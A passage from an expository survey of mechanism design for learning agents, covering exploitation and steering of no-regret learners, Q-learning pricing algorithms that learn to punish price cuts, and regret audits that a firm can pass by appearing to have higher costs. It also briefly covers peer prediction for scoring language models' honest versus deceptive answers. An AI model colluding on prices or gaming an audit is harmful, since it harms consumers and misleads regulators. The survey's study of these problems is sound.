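Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, agents report honestly throughout. Over T rounds with N agents, the total extra cost of not knowing the probabilities from the start grows roughly in proportion to N√T, and no mechanism of this kind can do better in the worst case. The average extra cost per round is therefore about a tenth as large over 10,000 rounds as over 100.

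This guarantee assumes that agents care only about their payment in the current round. An agent that looked further ahead might lie early on to make the designer's later payments more generous, a version of the ratchet effect.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, using it to evaluate and train them on tasks where reliable supervision is not available. Without an answer key, the method scores answers by how well they help predict one another. The paper reports that this favours honest and informative answers over deceptive ones. However, models with similar training may share mistakes, just as users can agree to rate products by the colour of the box, and mutual predictability alone cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared knowledge.

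## Mechanisms facing no-regret learners, from 2017

Advertisers bid repeatedly in the same kind of auction for places beside search results, and many use software that adjusts their bids based on results. Denis Nekipelov and colleagues found in 2015 that most bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing was consistent with no-regret learning. No-regret learning is a much weaker assumption than equilibrium play, but a designer who knows that agents learn this way can exploit them or lead them to a better equilibrium than they would find by themselves.

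### Regret and exponential weights

A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned over the rounds so far, minus what the learner earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls towards zero over time, whatever the other agents do.

Always choosing the action with the highest total payoff so far does not achieve this. An opponent who can predict the learner's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then gets nothing, while some fixed action would have got at least 1/2 per round on average. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that the same method works against any learner that doesn't randomise.

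Exponential weights, a standard algorithm from the 1990s, does randomise. Each of k actions starts with a weight of 1. After every round, the learner multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is what that action paid or would have paid, h is the highest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. With ε set to √(ln k / n) for a game of n rounds, its expected average regret is at most

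2h √(ln k / n).

In the prisoner's dilemma from the running example, k is 2 and h is 3, so the average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.05. The learning rate is small, about 0.008, but defecting yields 1 more than cooperating in every round, and after 1,000 rounds the learner cooperates about 6% of the time. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took has to try the others too. The best-known algorithm for that case, Exp3, has a looser bound of 2.63h √(k ln k / n), or about 0.09 in this game.

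Exponential weights and Exp3 are both mean-based, which means they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best total. This makes them easy to exploit, because an action with a good early record keeps the highest total long after it has stopped yielding payoffs.

### What learners' play approaches

The actions of no-regret learners may never converge, but the overall record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and advises each agent to repeat what it did in that round. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the advice, rather than following it, which is equivalent to the no-regret condition.

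In a correlated equilibrium, an agent must also have no reason to depart from the advice after hearing it. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties are worse than losses. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6, and two agents take turns playing scissors against the other's paper. Each averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have averaged less because of the ties, so neither agent has any regret. But each loses whenever it plays paper, and would have won those rounds with rock.

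Swap regret measures this missed opportunity as the gain an agent could have made by choosing, for each action, another action to replace it with every time it was used. Here it averages 1 per round, because the agent would have gained 2 in half of the rounds. If every agent's average swap regret approaches zero, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour (2007) showed how to build a learner with low swap regret from ordinary no-regret learners. The learner runs one copy of the ordinary algorithm for each action, and each copy handles the rounds in which the learner takes that action. The learner consults each copy exactly as often as it plays that copy's action, so it consults the copy for rock, say, as often as it plays rock. Each copy's no-regret guarantee then ensures that no replacement for its action would have done much better. Hartline bounds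 the average swap regret by 2h √(k ln k / n), only √k times the bound for ordinary regret.

### What a leader can secure

An agent that knows it faces a learner can act as a leader. Its Stackelberg value is the most it could earn by committing publicly to a mix of actions when the other agent makes the best reply. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the Stackelberg value is 3.5, and a leader that plays its first action 49% of the time averages 3.49.

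Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the learner's actions. The leader only has to play roughly the same mix of actions in every round until the learner finds the best reply.

They also asked when the leader can get more. It can't if the game is constant-sum, meaning one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Nor can it if the learner has only two actions, so 3.5 is the most any leader can average in Garrido-Merchán's game. A learner with two actions and no regret also has no swap regret, because the gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. If the learner has three or more actions, or if there is private information, a leader can sometimes do much better.

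### Selling to a learner

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item to the same buyer in each of T rounds. The buyer's value changes from round to round. In their example, there is a 50% chance that it is 1/4, a 25% chance that it is 1/2 and a 25% chance that it is 1, so it averages 1/2. A seller who posts a fixed price earns at most 1/4 per round on average, which prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve.

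Suppose the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps separate totals for each of its three possible values. The seller lets the buyer bid either 0, which never wins and costs nothing, or 1, which always wins. A bid of 1 is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

- **Value 1:** The buyer bids 1 throughout, since the price never exceeds its value.
- **Value 1/2:** Bidding 1 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The total doesn't fall back to zero until the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding 1.
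- **Value 1/4:** Bidding 1 gains 1/4 per round in the first half and then loses 3/4 per round. The total reaches zero two-thirds of the way through the game, and the buyer switches to 0.

Over 1,200 rounds, the seller earns nothing in the first 600, then sells at a price of 1 in each of the next 200. In the last 400, the buyer bids 1 only if its value is 1/2 or 1, so the seller makes a sale at that price in about half of them. The total revenue is about 400, compared with 300 from a fixed price.

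The buyer has no regret because, for each value, it does at least as well as it would have by always bidding 0 or always bidding 1. It can also stay out of any round, so individual rationality holds over the whole game, even though the buyer knowingly pays more than it values the item in many rounds. Overpaying can be reasonable because the buyer can't tell whether a high price is permanent or temporary.

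The seller can take almost the entire surplus, about 600 in this example, by adding more possible bids, each with its own free period followed by an expensive one. The same auction works for any distribution of the buyer's values.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any number of buyers with similar values. The seller then has to find out who values the item most in each round, so the auction must lead buyers with different values to make different bids. It alternates between ordinary second-price auctions, which build up a good record for each of these bids, and the same auctions with large surcharges for the winner. Cai and colleagues describe the auction as fairly impractical and present it as a limit on what a seller could achieve.

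A buyer can partly protect itself by never bidding more than its value. In the example, the seller can then charge winning bidders what they bid and lower the minimum bid over time. A bid of 1/2 always wins, while a bid of 1/4 loses for the first third of the game and wins afterwards. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it switches to the lower bid as soon as that starts to win. When its value is 1, it keeps bidding 1/2, because bidding 1/4 throughout would have earned it less in total until the last round. The buyer wins every round in both cases, but pays an average of 1/2 with the higher value and 1/3 with the lower one. No truthful auction could produce this result, because a buyer who valued the item at 1 would gain by claiming to value it at 1/2. The seller earns about 350 over 1,200 rounds, compared with 300 from a fixed price.

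### Exploiting a learner with three actions

The seller's advantage does not depend on private information. Deng and colleagues give a game in which both agents' payoffs are known and a leader still earns more than its Stackelberg value. The leader chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first. In the version below, the learner's payoff for Top and Left is 0.1.

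| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader gets −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, it averages at most 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

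Against a mean-based learner, the leader can play Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. After 500 rounds, Left's total payoff is 50, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −500. Once the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so after about 50 rounds its total falls below Right's and the learner plays Right for the remaining 450. Middle is the best reply to Bottom and gains 1 per round, but its total only catches up with Right's at the end of the game. The leader earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. As Left's payoff against Top shrinks from 0.1 towards 0, the learner leaves Left sooner and the leader's average approaches 1.

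The learner finishes with a total of about 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

### Why learners without swap regret resist

A learner that avoids swap regret would have abandoned Right quickly, because it compares Right with the other actions only over the rounds in which it plays Right. Middle's payoff would have been 1 higher in each of those rounds, and Middle's poor results in the first half of the game would not have affected the comparison.

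Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the leader played its own actions in certain proportions. The action b must be a best reply to those proportions, since otherwise the learner would have gained by replacing b in those rounds. The leader could therefore have committed to the same proportions from the start and earned the same average with b as the reply. By definition, that average cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. This is true for each of the learner's actions, so the leader's average over all rounds cannot exceed the Stackelberg value either.

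Real learners always have some swap regret left. If it averages r per round, Hartline shows that the leader can gain at most Cr above its Stackelberg value, where C depends on the game and can be very large. Suppose the leader earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner earns 0.01 when it plays Right against Up, and all other payoffs are 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if the leader always plays Up and the learner always plays Left, the leader earns 1 per round while the learner's swap regret is only 0.01 per round. A designer should check how much the leader can gain from small mistakes by the learner in a particular game before relying on low swap regret to limit that gain.

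Private information makes the protection harder to achieve. In the seller's example, the buyer has only two possible bids, so by the argument for two actions it has no swap regret with any of its values. The seller still earns more than its Stackelberg value of 1/4 per round. The buyer's mistake is never comparing what it does across values. With a value of 1/2, it would have done better to copy what it did with a value of 1/4, which was to stop buying after two-thirds of the game.

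Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that makes this comparison. For each value, it has no regret towards any fixed bid or towards bidding as it did with any lower value. The second condition closely resembles incentive compatibility, since an agent that would not gain by acting as if its value were lower has no reason to report a lower value. Against this learner, the seller can earn no more than it would from the best fixed price. Hartline credits Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) with the general finding that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions than no swap regret.

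### Reporting to one's own agent

People who delegate bidding to a learning agent have to tell it what the item is worth to them. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan (2022) found that users can gain by lying to their own agents about this value in a second-price auction, even though an honest bid is a dominant strategy there. Users do best to tell their agents the truth in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid and honest bidding is a mistake.

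Suppose two users value an item at 10 and 8 and tell their agents so. In a second-price auction, the agent with the higher value learns to bid enough to win every time. The other agent then earns 0 from any losing bid, so it has no reason to raise its bids to 8. Its bids can stay scattered below 8, and the winner pays less than 8 on average. The second user may therefore gain by claiming a value of 12. His agent now wins, and may pay less than 8 because the first agent's losing bids are scattered too.

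In a first-price auction, the losing agent can profit by outbidding any winning bid below 8, and it eventually learns to do so. This pushes the winner's bid up to about 8, the value that the losing user declared. The users are therefore in roughly the same position as people bidding for themselves in a second-price auction, and have no reason to lie. Whether a mechanism is truthful depends on who bids as well as on the payment rule.

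Nobody reports a value to the designer in either case, but she can estimate one from the bids. Nekipelov and colleagues' method, which Hartline sets out, assumes only that the bidder has low regret. Suppose a bidder wins 60% of auctions and pays an average of 0.30 per auction, counting the ones it loses. The records show that a higher bid would have won 80% at an average cost of 0.50, and a lower bid would have won 40% at 0.18. If the bidder doesn't regret having passed up either alternative, its value v must satisfy

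0.6v − 0.30 ≥ 0.8v − 0.50 and 0.6v − 0.30 ≥ 0.4v − 0.18,

so v is between 0.6 and 1. If the bidder might have a regret of up to 0.02 per auction, the range widens to between 0.5 and 1.1. Hartline reports that a later method of this kind, by Gali Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2021), predicted bidders' reactions to changes in an auction better than classical methods that assume equilibrium.

Regret can also replace assumptions about beliefs. Traditional models often assume a common prior, meaning that the designer and the agents agree on how likely each state of the world is. Modibo Camara, Jason Hartline and Aleck Johnsen (2020) dropped this assumption and let both sides learn from experience. Cai and colleagues note that the designer in this model aims for a no-regret guarantee of her own. The agent's behavior has to satisfy a condition related to swap regret, on the reasoning that an agent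 that acts differently in different rounds must have information that distinguishes them and should have made full use of it.

### Promises that cost nothing

A designer who knows how agents learn can also use that knowledge to help them. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, but a hunter will choose hare if he doubts that the other will hunt stag.

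Suppose a designer promises 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 3.1 (paid by the designer) |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag is now dominant. If both hunters respond to this, neither hunts alone and the designer pays nothing.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called this approach k-implementation, where k is the amount the designer ends up paying. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2004 result that a designer can make each agent's part in any equilibrium without randomisation a dominant strategy, and end up paying nothing. If all payoffs are between 0 and 1, she promises to pay 1 to any agent that plays its part when somebody else doesn't. An agent has no reason to deviate when everybody else complies, because the target is an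 equilibrium, and when somebody doesn't, the promised payment is at least as large as anything it could gain by deviating. Monderer and Tennenholtz also observed that only equilibria can be implemented without payment.

The agents must believe that the designer would pay, and the promise must not be so large that it makes collusion profitable. With a promise of 3.1, two hunters who arranged for one of them to hunt hare would receive 6.1 between them, less than the 8 they get from a stag. If the promise were above 5, they would gain from this arrangement by sharing the money.

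Learners have to discover the benefit of hunting stag, so the designer will pay something at first. Over a million rounds, exponential weights has an average regret of at most 0.0067 in this game. With a promise of 3.1, a learner earns at least 0.1 less from hunting hare than from hunting stag, whatever the other does, so it can hunt hare in at most 6.7% of rounds on average. The designer therefore pays at most about 0.2 per hunter per round on average. Over 100 million rounds, the limits on hare hunting and on payments are both ten times lower.

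The designer can end up paying less by promising more. If the designer promises 4, a learner earns 1 less by hunting hare in every case, so it hunts hare in at most 0.67% of rounds. The limit on average payments falls below 0.03, and the hunters still can't gain by colluding, since 4 + 3 is less than 8.

### Steering learners to an equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues call the general problem "steering". A mediator watches no-regret learners play a game for T rounds and may pay them but never charge them. The mediator aims to make play approach a chosen equilibrium while the average payment falls towards zero.

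They first proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every game. Suppose two learners are in a bad equilibrium. Whenever the mediator's offers make it unprofitable to stay there, the learners switch to actions that together earn them more than 1/2 in payments, then return as soon as the offers stop. A budget of B runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the learners stay in the bad equilibrium from then on. Their average regret still vanishes because they incurred regret in only a limited number of rounds.

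The total budget must therefore grow with T, but it can grow more slowly than T. In games where all agents act once and at the same time, the mediator supplements the free promises described above with a small bonus α for playing the target action. The promises alone may leave an agent indifferent, and an indifferent learner can play any action without regret. If the agents' average regret is of order r, they fail to play the target action in at most a share of rounds proportional to r/α. A larger bonus reduces these failures but costs more, and the best compromise sets α in proportion to √r. Since r typically shrinks like T^(−1/2), both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

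In games with several stages, the same rates hold if the mediator sees each agent's whole strategy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. If she sees only what happened, no fixed limit on the payment in each round is high enough for every game.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a stag hunt for n hunters. In some rounds one hunter, picked at random, chooses alone, and in others the hunters choose in turn until somebody chooses hare. A hunter can't tell which kind of round it is in. Suppose everyone hunts hare and the mediator wants to reward a hunter for choosing stag. If she pays hunters who choose alone, she will have to keep paying once everyone hunts stag. She could instead pay a hunter who chooses stag just before somebody else chooses hare, since this never happens when everyone hunts stag. But a hunter has only 1/n as many chances to earn this payment,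 so it would have to be more than n/2 to change the hunter's mind. With enough hunters, the required payment exceeds any fixed limit.

If the limit can grow slowly with the number of rounds T, steering works again. However, average payments shrink only like T^(−1/8), so the mediator needs 256 times as many rounds to halve them.

Some good equilibria require agents to randomise, and payments alone may not lead learners to them. Zhang and colleagues show that the mediator can steer agents to these equilibria, and many others, if she can also recommend actions and reward agents for following her recommendations. If she sees the agents' whole strategies, she can work out the best equilibrium while steering them towards it.

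*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extended this to a mediator who sees only outcomes and doesn't know the agents' payoffs. She first offers various payments and infers from the agents' reactions how much they prefer one action to another. The number of observations she needs grows like 1/e², where e is the error she will accept. She then uses these estimates to choose an equilibrium and steer the agents towards it. The table gives the rates for games with several stages, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

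| What the mediator sees | What she knows at the start | Distance from target | Average payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strategies | Payoffs and target | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Outcomes only | Payoffs and target | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Whole strategies | Payoffs | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Outcomes only | Neither | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) | Yorulmaz and Başar |

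The last result needs a stronger assumption about the agents. The mediator labels each round with a context, and every agent must learn separately within each context, so that what happens while the mediator is estimating payoffs doesn't affect the agents' later behaviour. The ratchet effect could also return if agents planned ahead.

### Why cooperation can need permanent payments

Steering is cheap only if the target is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each agent gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose learners play this game in every round and respond only to that round's payoffs. A learner that cooperates in a share c of rounds earns an average of c less per round than it would by always defecting, so it can avoid regret only if the designer's payments make up the difference. To keep both agents cooperating,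 the designer must pay each of them at least 1 per round forever. Cooperation raises their combined payoff from 2 to 4, so these payments use up the entire gain.

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, found a similar limit in a game where two agents decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A mediator knows the conditions and can send the agents a signal about them. In some versions of the game, signals and vanishing payments aren't enough to steer both agents to the outcome she wants, so she has to keep paying a constant average amount. Informing the agents well before they start can speed up their learning, but doesn't remove the need for payments.

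A designer who can impose fines avoids this cost. Under the contract described earlier, in which each agent owes the other 1.5 for defecting, cooperation is dominant and no money changes hands once both have learned to cooperate. Steering assumes the mediator can only give money, so she can't threaten agents with fines.

She could instead change what the agents choose between. Suppose each agent chooses one of two strategies for a whole relationship with δ = 0.8: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. If both choose the second strategy, they always cooperate and each averages 2 per round. If both always defect, each averages 1. If they choose differently, the agent that always defects averages 1.4, and the other averages 0.8 because it cooperates in the first round while its partner defects.

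This game is a stag hunt. Retaliating is the best reply to an agent that retaliates, but against an agent that always defects it does slightly worse than defecting. The designer can make retaliating dominant by promising slightly more than 0.2 per round to an agent that retaliates against a constant defector, and she pays nothing once both agents have learned to retaliate. But the agents must learn by comparing payoffs over the whole relationship, because a learner that compares only the payoffs of single rounds will still defect.

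## Reinforcement learners under punishment, ratings and contracts, from 2018

A learner that compares only the payoffs of single rounds defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but one that remembers the previous round can discover retaliation by itself. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving through trial and error. The agent observes its situation, called the state, then acts and receives a reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward it expects over time. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, the agent updates the estimate:

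new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · (highest Q in the next state)].

Here r is the reward just received, δ is the weight on future rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random.

In the running example with δ = 0.8, a Q-learner learns to cooperate if its partners all cooperate until it defects and then defect forever. Over many such relationships, its estimates after a round of mutual cooperation approach 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. But Hartline points out that Q-learning assumes an environment that responds to each action in a fixed way. Other agents that are also learning violate this assumption, so the method's guarantees can't be used to predict what two Q-learners will learn to do together.

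### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learners can discover sanctions that no designer wanted. They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a Q-learner that chose among 15 prices in every round. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each algorithm had to learn 3,375 estimates. The algorithms could not communicate, and their code contained no reference to cooperation or punishment.

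The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they act as a single monopolist. It was usually between 70% and 90%. In the main example it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The researchers ran a deviation test to see whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, because high prices alone don't show this. After prices had settled, they forced one firm to make the price cut that was most profitable for a single round, then let both algorithms carry on. The other firm cut its price in response, and both returned to their old prices over the next several rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first lost more in this price war than it had gained from the cut. The cartel in Green and Porter's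 model deters cheating in much the same way, but its members have to plan their price wars.

### Punishment or slow learning

Critics doubt that seemingly collusive prices always depend on punishment. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) argued that such prices can result from too little exploration rather than from sophisticated strategies.

An agent that doesn't explore enough can keep an outdated estimate. Suppose two Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1, no memory of past rounds and no concern for future ones happen to be cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Each values cooperation at 2 and defection at 1, which is what it earned when both last defected. If one tries defecting, it earns 3, but its estimate for defection rises only to 1.2. It has to defect seven times in all before that estimate exceeds 2. If it stops exploring before then, both keep cooperating, although neither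 can punish the other.

Hartline reports that John Asker and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of explanation with Q-learners that had no memory. When the algorithms learned only from the price they had charged, prices rose above the competitive level. When they also learned what every other price would have earned, prices were competitive.

Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2022) found a similar effect in auctions with two Q-learning bidders. Bids approached the item's value in second-price auctions but settled well below it in first-price auctions. They became competitive again when the auctioneer told the bidders the lowest bid that would have won, because the bidders could then work out what other bids would have earned. If the bidders use no-regret learning instead, the losing agent in a first-price auction eventually learns to raise its bids, so a designer needs to know how the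 bidders learn before choosing an auction format.

Both explanations seem to be right in different cases. Algorithms without memory can't retaliate, so their high prices must have another cause. Calvano's algorithms had memory, and their response to a price cut made the cut unprofitable. The remedy depends on the cause, since better feedback can correct an outdated estimate but won't necessarily make an algorithm abandon a profitable threat. Slow learning also limits what the simulations imply about real firms. Prices typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and a firm that changed its price once an hour would need 57 years for 500,000 rounds.

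### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's behaviour, such as in how often it changed its prices. Among adopting stations, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

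In a 2020 version of the study, margins in two-station markets rose by 28% after both stations adopted the software, but the rise began only about a year after adoption. This delay fits algorithms that slowly learn to keep prices high. But the researchers could not see the software, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts or whether it used Q-learning.

### Auditing for regret

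Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, and a regulator who reads a Q-learner's source code will find no agreement and no sign of intent. Jason Hartline and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed auditing what an algorithm does. A firm passes if its prices have low swap regret. An algorithm fails if it keeps its price high only because rivals would retaliate against a cut, since a lower price would have earned more against the prices those rivals actually charged. Firms can still use private information about demand, and any firm can pass without its rivals' help by using a suitable learning algorithm.

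The test can need a great deal of data. With k possible prices, a highest price of p, a probability of at least e that the firm tries each price, and a tolerated regret of r, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict grows like

(k · p / (e · r))²,

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. With ten prices up to 10, a 1% chance of trying each one and a tolerated regret of 0.1, this comes to 10 billion. That is a worst-case guarantee, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but firms that rarely experiment will be hard to audit.

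A firm can also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. Suppose it can sell 10 units at a price of 5 or 14 units at a price of 4. If each unit costs 1 to make, the higher price earns 40 and the lower price earns 42, so charging 5 leaves regret. If each unit costs 2, the higher price earns 30 and the lower price earns 28. An auditor who doesn't know the cost has to accept the higher price as competitive. Hartline reports that these false negatives occurred in a simulation with Q-learners.

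Low regret for one seller doesn't guarantee low prices either. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) proved that when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other then optimises against it, prices can end up close to the monopoly level without any threats. In Hartline's example, a leader commits to a high price, and its rival's best reply is a fairly high price too. The leader would fail the audit and the follower would pass. A seller that overcharges out of ignorance would also fail, so a failed audit doesn't prove collusion.

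### Learners that pay one another

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA to encourage cooperation between learners. A LOLA agent estimates how its behaviour will change its opponent's next update and accounts for this in its own learning. Two LOLA agents often learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners defected.

Jiachen Yang and colleagues (2020) let agents influence one another more directly, with each agent learning how much to reward others for their actions. An agent works out how a reward would change the recipient's next update, and how the recipient's new policy would affect the giver's own reward. It adjusts the rewards it gives accordingly.

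The running example shows why a self-interested agent would pay. If A pays B 1.1 for cooperating, B gains 0.1 more by cooperating than by defecting. A also gains, since it pays 1.1 for a benefit of 2. If both agents offer this payment, cooperating is the dominant strategy for each, the payments cancel out, and both end up with 2. In one of Yang's experiments, two agents could collect apples that grew only if someone cleaned a river. One learned to clean the river while the other collected apples and paid it for cleaning.

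But A would offer up to 2 for B's cooperation, so B could gain by refusing to cooperate for less than, say, 1.9 until A learned to offer that much. Yang's experiments tested whether learners found cooperation but did not test whether a recipient could profit by holding out. Later work suggests this is a real danger. Chris Lu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent over its opponents' whole learning histories. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to exploit ordinary learners and earn more than it would have from mutual cooperation.

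### A tax designer that learns

*The AI Economist*, published by Stephan Zheng and colleagues in 2022, had a central planner set transfers. Simulated workers with different skills gathered materials, traded them and built houses. The planner, also a reinforcement learner, set a tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Its reward rose with both productivity and equality. In a 2020 version, it scored at least 16% higher on this combined measure than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

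The workers learned at the same time as the planner, and some learned to lower their taxes by changing when they earned income. Under a yearly schedule that takes 50% of the first 10 units and 10% of the rest, a worker who earns 10 in each of two years pays 10 in total, while a worker who earns 20 in one year and nothing in the other pays 6. The planner outperformed the alternatives even against workers who had learned to exploit its taxes. But workers could not hide income from the planner, and hiding income is harder to counter than shifting it.

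A planner could instead charge each agent for the harm it does to others. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) extends the VCG rule to reinforcement learners that may use different algorithms and plan over different horizons. It also applies this approach to pollution, with tradable permits that let agents discover the price of the harm themselves.

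### Contracts

Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents agree on their own transfers. One agent proposes a binding contract that specifies payments for particular actions or outcomes, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the agents play the game with these payments added to their rewards. The researchers first trained the agents under many contracts to help them judge proposals.

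They proved that if everybody can observe the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium in which agents act in their own interest at each stage maximises total reward. The proposer can keep everything beyond what the others need to accept, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. In the running example, the proposer can take the earlier contract, with its payment of 1.5 for defecting, and add a fee of 1 that the other agent pays to the proposer. Both then cooperate, and the proposer ends up with 3. The other agent gets 1, the same as without a contract, so the proposer takes the entire gain.

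In simulations of shared resources, such as the river that needed cleaning, contracts led learners to higher total rewards. The theorem covers an agent that looks for a profitable deviation by itself, but not agents that hide what they do. A contract can only reward conduct that somebody can observe, and if it rewards measured work, learners may neglect everything else, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

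### Mediators

A mediator can act on an agent's behalf, which avoids the need for payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and to defect for the one that delegates if only one does. Delegating is then at least as good as acting alone, whatever the other agent does.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside agents that could delegate to it. They first trained it only to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed in a public goods game with three agents. Each agent could contribute 1 unit, and the total was doubled and shared equally. If two agents delegated, the mediator contributed for both, and each netted 1/3. The third gained 4/3 by keeping its unit and still receiving a share, but would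 have gained only 1 by delegating, so it stayed out.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints to the mediator's training. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent that stays out must not do better than if it had delegated. When two agents delegate, the mediator's best response is to have them contribute only 75% of the time. This lowers the outsider's expected gain from 4/3 to 1, so it no longer profits by staying out. In training, the mediator learned to have them contribute 77% of the time. The table gives the average reward as a share of what agents would earn if everyone contributed.

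| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Mediator that only maximises reward** | 65% | under 1% | 1% |
| **Mediator with both constraints** | 89% | 83% | 82% |

The constraints also limit how often the mediator sacrifices one agent to raise the total payoff. In another game, the mediator could get a total of 5 by leaving the second agent with nothing, or 4 by having both agents cooperate. Without the constraints, it left the second agent with nothing, and that agent refused to delegate. With them, it did this only about 40% of the time, so the second agent received enough overall to make delegating worthwhile.

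Agents can learn to exploit this design, since they look for profitable ways to opt out throughout training. Its protection weakened in a ten-round version of the public goods game with three agents. Even with the constraints, they earned 48% of the maximum when they could leave after any round, compared with 99% when they had to commit for the whole game. Ivanov and colleagues left open what happens if several agents deviate together.

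A mediator may also need information that only the agents have. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) trains a mechanism that recommends a complete policy to each agent based on the hidden type the agent reports, much as a navigation app suggests a route after the user enters a destination. An agent might lie about its type to change what others do, then ignore its own recommendation to take advantage of them. During training, a separate learner therefore searches for each agent's best combination of lying and disobedience, and the mechanism is penalized for whatever this learner could gain.

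Guresti and colleagues report total rewards close to those of methods that train agents to cooperate, with much weaker incentives to cheat. Some incentive generally remains, because the mechanism cannot use payments. The test for cheating can miss cheats that its learner fails to find, and it considers only one cheat at a time.

### Why learners settle on bad reputation norms

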